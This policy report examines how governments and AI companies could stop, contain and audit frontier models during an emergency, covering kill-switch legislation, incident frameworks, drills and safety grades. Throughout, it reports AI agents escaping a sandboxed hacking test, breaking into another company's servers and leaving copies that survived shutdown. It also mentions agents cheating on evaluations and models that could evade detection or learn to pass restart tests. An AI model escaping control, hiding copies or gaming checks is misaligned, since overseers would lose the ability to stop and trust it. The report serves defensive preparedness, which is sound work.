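The government has already shown that it can get a frontier model switched off quickly. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, so the order also covered in-house use (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic said the government's reasoning was wrong but took both models offline within hours (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

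The government had used export law, which Lieu's office calls awkward. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A company can't correct a mistake or fix a real fault if nobody tells it what the problem is. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can cite the events of June as a reason to replace improvised orders with a clear procedure, while Anthropic can cite them as a reason to involve a judge.

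The Kill Switch Act would not fully solve this problem. The department would have to explain its decision to Congress, but the bill does not require it to give the company its reasons. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

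An administration could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. Almost any frontier developer could have a covered incident, since one concealed action is enough. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six successful solutions to its hardest tasks involved cheating. Officials could search for incidents at one company while ignoring them at another. The requirement that orders be proportionate would help the company in court, but perhaps not until weeks after the order.

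A short order would deal with much of this. The department could stop a model for 72 hours, giving written reasons, and would then need a court's approval to extend the order. If the department was wrong, a company earning $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $82 million, which is less than the $100 million in damage that counts as an emergency under the bill. A mistaken order against an in-house model would cost much less because no customers depend on it, so the case for letting officials act first is stronger there.

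Bill Gates rejects the idea of a kill switch and would rather require companies to monitor their models. Gates argues that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that the debate "shows how nontechnical various people are". Gates is right that OpenAI's agents did not stop the company from shutting them down. But OpenAI spent days looking for copies of the model and still missed one. A rule requiring companies to prove they can stop a model quickly would have been useful even though the model did not resist.

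### When the system has already spread

A shutdown order reaches only the copies of a model that the developer controls. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Once the system has spread, the government also needs power over cloud providers and network operators. The Kill Switch Act does not provide that power unless those companies themselves meet the Act's definition.

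Gruetzemacher's framework sorts measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure such as cloud regions and networks. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. This is a strong reason to give officials and companies a fast, limited power to act while the problem is still confined to one facility.

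The framework also distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the adversarial kind, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. Under the framework, officials should respond step by step, with more senior approval for each escalation, and keep every emergency measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In the accidental kind, systems interact too fast for people to follow, or people have come to depend on them too heavily. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which stop activity automatically and reset easily, like the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too quickly. Companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty.

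Responders may not know in the first hour whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 as if resetting a circuit-breaker, but the agents soon found a new way out. It would be safer to respond to every serious incident with an automatic stop, as for an accident, and to restart only after the checks that an adversarial incident requires.

Officials will also hesitate to order a Class 1 or Class 2 measure if hospitals and food supplies depend on the same networks. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making those services more resilient first, which would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever escaped.

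### Wider plans for a government response

The power to shut down an AI system is only one part of a response. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a complete response system modelled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A developer would write a "national security case", a safety case about threats to national security, for each frontier AI system it deploys. Anything that weakened this case would count as an incident. The developer would report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate containment across departments. The agency could then investigate, with some access to the model's internals, and require changes to the developer's safety procedures.

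Apollo's definition would have worked well for OpenAI if it had applied to in-house testing. A national security case would almost certainly have included the claim that the test environment had no internet access. That claim became false on May 26, and OpenAI would have had to report the change within a day of noticing it. The definition would work less well for a danger nobody had thought to include in the case.

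Wasil and colleagues focus on the federal response. They propose that if AI research began to accelerate out of control, the government should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours. They speculate that over the following weeks or years, the United States might nationalise the most advanced AI development and seek a treaty with China. The 48-hour plan looks sensible, though the company's staff would have to do much of the work. Nationalisation would take far longer than the emergency allows, and the government would still need the same researchers.

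China has more emergency planning for AI in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The paper proposes that regulators also require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to state in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards. It compares these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they would help less once a model is out of control. The guidelines address providers of AI services, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

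The Chinese system has the clearest chain of command, and Apollo's proposal has the best definition of an incident for a company's staff to apply. Wasil and colleagues are the most specific about what officials need to know before an emergency starts. A government could combine all three, but it would still need Gruetzemacher's measures to handle an AI system that had spread beyond its developer.

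### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

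Very little else about the channel is public. Neither government appears to have said who answers it, which incidents it is for, or whether anyone has used it.

An early call to China would be most useful if an American model attacked a Chinese organisation without anyone directing it. If OpenAI's agents had broken into servers in Shanghai instead of Hugging Face's, China would have seen a skilled attack coming from an American company's network. The caller could have explained that the attack was an accident and given Chinese defenders the addresses and stolen passwords they needed to stop it. China might not have believed the explanation, but it could have checked the technical details against its own records.

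The channel would help much less with stolen weights if China were the suspected thief, because China would have good reason to deny the theft. American officials would also hesitate to describe a dangerous model to a rival. The two governments could agree now on a short first message that reveals little: which systems are under attack, how to recognise the attack traffic, what the sender has already shut down, and when the sender will call again.

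## Rehearsing the plan and judging whether it works

Someone who has to stop a model at night, or tell another company about an attack, has probably never done so before. A company can use exercises to find out beforehand how well its staff would manage. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. In a live drill, staff carry out the steps on real systems while someone times them.

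A tabletop exercise tests the decisions people would make during a failure. It can reveal that two managers each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that nobody has a cloud provider's night phone number. But participants only imagine that the model stops when someone gives the order, so the exercise can't show whether the shutdown works. It would not have exposed the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July.

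A live drill tests tools and records, and a good one could reveal a forgotten checkpoint. It tests judgement much less, since stopping a harmless workload has no downside for anyone. A drill that starts with an alert also doesn't test whether anyone would notice the problem, so a company could pass every such drill and still miss a real emergency because no alert arrived. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

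### What the published exercises found

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise the institute ran on April 8, 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. As the scenario went on, they also had to deal with signs of foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

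One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possible threat. He is probably right, but a company's first steps are much the same in most scenarios. Staff stop the model, cut its connections, save the evidence and call the people at risk, and they can practise these steps without knowing which emergency will come.

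*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which starts when rogue AI agents are already carrying out a global cyberattack. Participants acted as a committee of the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a quick way to identify the attacker. Many also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that view largely reflects the scenario's design, in which the agents spread widely before anyone meets to discuss them. The need to identify the attacker quickly is the more useful finding for AI companies, because the agents' developer may be the only organisation that can quickly say whose they are.

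RAND ran the European exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer.

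The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to share. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had funded, because that would mean admitting a failure. When they discussed warning the public, they found that specific advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning or silence. RAND suggests that governments could use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers.

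Between 45 and 60 people took part in the European sessions, enough to show which arrangements officials lack. But the exercises all concerned government decisions, so a company can't learn from them how long its own on-call engineer would take to stop a model, or whether its lawyers would delay a warning to a victim.

### A half-day exercise for an in-house model

The exercise below is for about ten people at an invented company. Whoever is on the real roster for the coming weekend plays the on-call engineer. The incident commander, a deputy, the head of research, the person who would approve a restart, and people from security, law and communications play themselves. One facilitator plays everyone outside the company, and an observer records times.

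Everyone begins with the same facts:

- It is 02:00 on a Saturday. The incident commander is on a flight until 11:00, and the deputy is asleep at home.
- An unreleased model is running about 2,000 agents for 300 researchers. Its weights fill 2 terabytes.
- Forty of those agents are taking a hacking test with their safeguards off, in an environment that should have no internet access.
- The security team uses the same model to sort its alerts.
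- The company has trained two other models on the model's outputs and plans to release one of them in five weeks.

| Time in the room | Time in the scenario | New development | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | Saturday, 02:10 | A monitor reports that two agents in the hacking test are passing messages through a shared file store. The test's owner calls this normal and wants the run to finish at 06:00. | Whether to pause the two agents, the whole test or nothing, and who decides while the commander is in the air |
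| 10:00 | Saturday, 09:00 | A company that hosts software announces that unknown AI agents have broken into its systems. | Whether to search the company's own outgoing traffic, and whom to phone |
| 10:45 | Saturday, 13:00 | Security staff find that 90 gigabytes have left a machine that stores the model's weights. The login belongs to an employee who says she was asleep. | Whether to cut the connections, and whether to suspend all of the model's agents, including those sorting alerts |
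| 11:30 | Monday, 10:00 | The head of research wants the model back to keep the release on schedule. A journalist has heard about the transfer and will publish at noon. | Whether any use may resume, who approves it, and what to tell each outside party |

The facilitator answers only the questions players ask. The second development copies Hugging Face's announcement in July. Players who ask for a search of outgoing traffic learn ten minutes later that their own agents contacted the victim; otherwise, they hear it from the journalist on Monday.

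In the third development, the 90 gigabytes could be nearly three-quarters of a full copy if the intruder compressed the weights first, but players may dismiss it as less than 5% of the model. Even if the weights were compressed, cutting the connections could still prevent the theft of the rest. The facilitator should not reveal whether the intruder is a person or the model itself.

If the players suspend the model, the facilitator takes away their AI tools for the rest of the morning. People who normally use an AI system to read logs and draft messages then have to do both by hand, as they would in a real suspension. This may be the most instructive part of the exercise.

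The fourth development works best if the head of research argues hard, preferably using the real release date and the real consequences of missing it. The approver will find it easier to refuse in an exercise than in a real incident, so if they give in during the exercise, the company has learned that they would probably give in during an incident too.

| Measure | How the observer records it | Suggested pass mark |
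|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes from the first alert to an order that says exactly what to pause | 30 minutes |
| Copies missed | Players list every place where one of the company's actual models is running, and the observer compares this with a list made beforehand from computing records | None |
| Time to suspect their own agents | Scenario hours from the other company's announcement to a search of outgoing traffic | 4 hours |
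| Notices sent | Organisations told, out of those on the plan's list, and when | Every victim within an hour of the evidence |
| Unsupported statements | Claims in the notices that the players had no evidence for | None |
| Restart | Whether someone other than the model's owner checked written conditions first | Before any use resumes |

The copies measure uses real records because players could easily list every copy of an invented model. But the observer's list may have gaps, so a perfect score shows only that the players and the observer found the same copies.

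The European sessions suggest another test, in which the facilitator gives only the notices to someone who has not followed the exercise and who plays a government official. This person writes down what happened, who is in danger and what the government should do. If these answers are badly wrong, the notices need rewriting, even if the players sent them quickly.

The company should change the scenario each time, because staff who know that the traffic search will find something will always ask for it. In some scenarios, the alarm should be false. Otherwise staff may learn to shut everything down every time, which would be a bad habit in a job where nearly every alert is false.

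### A live drill

For a live drill, an organiser sets up a small, harmless model that only adds numbers. It runs in 200 agent sessions, one evaluation and one training job. The organiser also places 20 copies around the company's systems and keeps the only list. A few have misleading names, one is compressed, and one belongs to a scheduled job that restarts after someone stops it. Another is on a rented machine outside the company. Two are derivative models that the organiser made by training the original a little further.

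1. The organiser sends an alert through the ordinary paging system. It identifies the test model by a label, so that nobody stops real research by mistake.
2. The on-call engineer answers, decides what to do and gives the order.
3. Staff stop every session and job, search for copies and lock them away.
4. When staff say that they have finished, the organiser tries to load each of the 20 copies and to start a new session.
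5. Staff restore anything they stopped by accident, and the organiser counts it.

Staff should know which month a drill will happen in, but not the day or time. An unannounced drill would measure their reactions slightly better, but people who think an emergency is real might cut off a research cluster in the middle of a training run.

The observer needs to record four times: when someone answers the page, when someone gives the order, when the last session stops and when staff lock away the last copy. OpenAI's 35-second halt covers only the time between an order and its effect. A drill that timed only that interval would miss the delays that mattered most in July, which came before the first shutdown and during the search for copies.

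If staff find 17 of the 20 copies, a search for 40 equally hard-to-find copies of a real model would miss about six, and someone could still run those. If staff find all 20, the company can be 95% confident that its search finds at least 86% of copies like these. It can be less confident about copies that are better hidden than the organiser's.

Two changes make the drill harder. In the first, the organiser sends no alert. Instead, one of the harmless agents tries to contact an outside address that the company owns, which its environment should not allow, and the organiser waits to see whether anyone notices. This addresses Verma's concern about detection, at least for one kind of behaviour.

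In the second drill, an engineer plays a model that tries to keep running and may move its copies while staff search for them. This gives the searchers an opponent who reacts, but a real model would work much faster than an engineer and might have read the plan for the drill. The company should therefore keep its drill plans and results off any system its models can read, and out of their training data.

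One success is weak evidence that staff would succeed again. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Twelve successful drills in a row would raise that lower limit to 78%, and 29 would raise it to 90%. A company is unlikely to run 29 full drills, but it can page its on-call staff at random hours and ask them to stop one harmless session. Each test takes a few minutes and covers the part of OpenAI's response that most obviously went wrong in June.

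### The Future of Life Institute's criteria

People outside a company can't attend its drills, so they have to judge its plan in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators, with seven experts on the panel. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. It also sent the developers a survey, with a question about which of these five things they had in place:

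- The ability to roll back a released model worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year that included in-house use.
- The ability to tighten safeguards or remove a particular ability, such as web browsing, worldwide, with a similar test.
- At least one full live drill or simulation in the past year.
- A written plan with a threshold for starting an emergency response, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week.
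- A 24-hour procedure and contacts for reaching the relevant government agencies, for each type of risk.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five. OpenAI answered in its own words, saying that it could roll models back quickly worldwide and had done so in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It also described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but did not mention a live drill or a test on in-house models. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. The survey results show no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the other four developers did not return the survey.

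If Z.ai's answers are accurate, it is the best-prepared developer in the world, but it has published no plan that an outsider could examine. The answers are consistent with what it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025, when it reported a live drill and a formal response plan. The panel gave it a D- overall. Z.ai also makes GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face used in its investigation. A worldwide rollback within 12 hours could cover the copies that Z.ai runs, but not those that other people have downloaded.

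The criteria are sensible, and requiring tests to include in-house models is particularly valuable. But 12 hours is a limit for a public product. A company that took 12 hours to stop agents as fast as OpenAI's would have met the standard and still let them do most of the damage. The criteria also cover going back to an earlier version of a model, but not whether staff can find every copy of the current one. For in-house models, the institute could ask companies how long they took to pause the model after an alert and how many copies they missed in their last drill.

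### What companies have published

Guidelight, a group that grades AI developers, graded companies' containment plans, which set out how a company would stop and confine a model that had gone wrong. In August 2026 it gave OpenAI 3 points out of 5, Google 2, xAI 1, and Anthropic and Meta 0. The descriptions below come mainly from evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 3.

| Company | Published measures that bear on in-house models | Guidelight's grade |
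|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monitor covers all standard in-house use of coding agents. Development halts at the highest risk threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards. | 3 |
| Google | The company adds safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judges in-house use too risky without them. | 2 |
| xAI | The company may fully shut down a system until it has a more targeted response. It has no public plan for monitoring in-house models. | 1 |
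| Anthropic | The company aims to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats. | 0 |
| Meta | The company regularly assesses catastrophic risk from in-house use and reports to authorities "as appropriate". | 0 |

Most of these measures are for detecting problems. They include little about who would stop a model, how much they would stop, or how they would confirm that it had worked. This fits Guidelight's low grades for Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic also published a risk report in August, but an assessment of how likely a catastrophe is doesn't give staff a plan to follow if the assessment is wrong.

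Some of the evidence quickly became outdated. On June 18, two weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Google had published a roadmap for policing the agents in its own research organisation. OpenAI published its escalation protocol on August 26 and described its automatic stops in November, so even a fair grade from August would now be out of date.

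The two sets of grades also disagree. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first overall with a C+ and gave xAI a failing grade, yet xAI scored higher than Anthropic on containment. The institute's index averages many subjects, including watermarks, whistleblowing and military work, so a company can do well in it without explaining how it would stop a model. The narrower containment grade and the documents behind it are more useful for judging how a company would handle an emergency.

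Companies have been withdrawing some of their firmest promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said in its first safety framework that it would pause development in some circumstances, said in the second that it might, and makes no such commitment in the current one. For its most serious threshold, Meta replaced an instruction to stop with "Develop with Mitigations". A company that will not promise a long pause in development could still promise to suspend a misbehaving model for a day.

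### Do the grades measure readiness?

Companies can reasonably object that such grades reward publication. A developer with a well-drilled team would score nothing if it kept its plan secret, while one with a well-written plan could score well even if nobody answered the emergency pager. The same problem affects *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. Its criteria are demanding, but it assesses what the frameworks commit companies to do, not whether the companies could do it if an emergency happened at night.

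Events in the summer of 2026 support the objection. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about its thresholds and on-call rotations in a survey that closed by early June. Later that month, its on-call staff advised against stopping the hacking test. Anthropic, which had a grade of 0, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began to search its records. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic had read about the Hugging Face break-in and was halting tests it ran itself. But nobody could have predicted the two responses from the companies' published plans.

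Companies' descriptions of their own progress are no more reliable. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it had fully implemented its safety framework. According to the same index, it remains unclear which body inside the company can halt deployment independently of its executives. Both statements can be true if the framework doesn't specify that body.

Publishing a plan still has some value. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, so after the next incident anyone can ask whether staff followed it. Outsiders couldn't do that if the rule were in a private document, even if employees followed it. A low grade therefore means that a company has given outsiders little reason to believe it is prepared, though it may be. The company could fix that by publishing more or by letting an outsider inspect its preparations.

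### What to publish

Some details of a plan would help an attacker, and a model might learn them too, either from the company's own files or from public text in its training data. Much of the plan can still be public:

| Publish | Keep private | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which roles may stop a model, and how much each may stop | Names and phone numbers | Someone could impersonate the commander or keep the line busy |
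| The kinds of behaviour that lead to a pause, and the time limit | Exact alert thresholds and the location of decoy passwords | An intruder or a model could stay just below the threshold |
| That the plan covers in-house models, training, testing and derivatives | Where the weights are and how traffic leaves the network | A thief needs both |
| The conditions for restarting a model, and who approves | The tests used to check them | A model could learn to pass the tests |
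| The date of the last drill, the times and the number of copies missed | Which copies staff missed, until someone has fixed the cause | The gap is still open |

Companies will resist the last row most, because none wants to announce that its staff missed three copies out of 20. Publishing results could also encourage companies to run easy drills. Staff might find every copy within ten minutes only because the organiser put all the copies in one folder. One of the better reasons to have an outside auditor is that they can see how hard the drill was and correct for it.

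### What an auditor could check in private

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. No common standard for such audits exists yet. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes Averi, a non-profit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, founded to help set one. A chart in the article grades audits from limited to very high assurance, with assurance rising as auditors get more access and make fuller assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

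OpenAI seems open in principle to outside validation. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists incident response among the subjects of the company's public governance framework and says that OpenAI's documents help turn broad commitments into practices that others can validate. But the part of the framework on incidents is thin, so an auditor would have very little to validate from the document alone and would need on-site access to judge an emergency plan.

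The auditor could start with the company's register of running models. Accountants checking a warehouse look for ledger items on the shelves, then look for shelf items in the ledger, and the second check finds stock that nobody recorded. Similarly, an auditor could pick 100 running jobs at random from the computers themselves, establish which model each one uses, and look for that model in the register. If 3% of jobs used unregistered models, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one job in 5,000 used a forgotten checkpoint, the chance of finding it would be 2%, so sampling can't replace a full search.

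The auditor could also page the on-call engineer on a night the auditor chooses, and interview several people on the roster separately. The auditor would give each person the same short case and ask what they would stop and whether they would check with anyone first. If four engineers give four different answers, the people who need the plan do not know it.

The most useful evidence may be the company's recent real alerts. The auditor could take the last 20 severe ones and compare what staff did with what the rules required. Staff know they are being watched during an exercise, whereas these records show what they did on an ordinary working day. An auditor who did this at OpenAI in the first week of July would have found the June 27 alert and could have asked why staff let the evaluation run.

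An audit needs limits, because the auditor's notes would be valuable to a thief. The auditor should work on the company's premises, take away no list of checkpoints or phone numbers, and report serious faults to the company first. The public result can be a single page that gives the date, what the auditor had access to, how long staff took to stop the model, how many copies they missed, and whether the company has fixed the faults found in the previous audit. The auditor should choose the date of the drill, hide the copies, and keep the difficulty about the same from year to year, so that any improvement in the results comes from a better response and not an easier drill.
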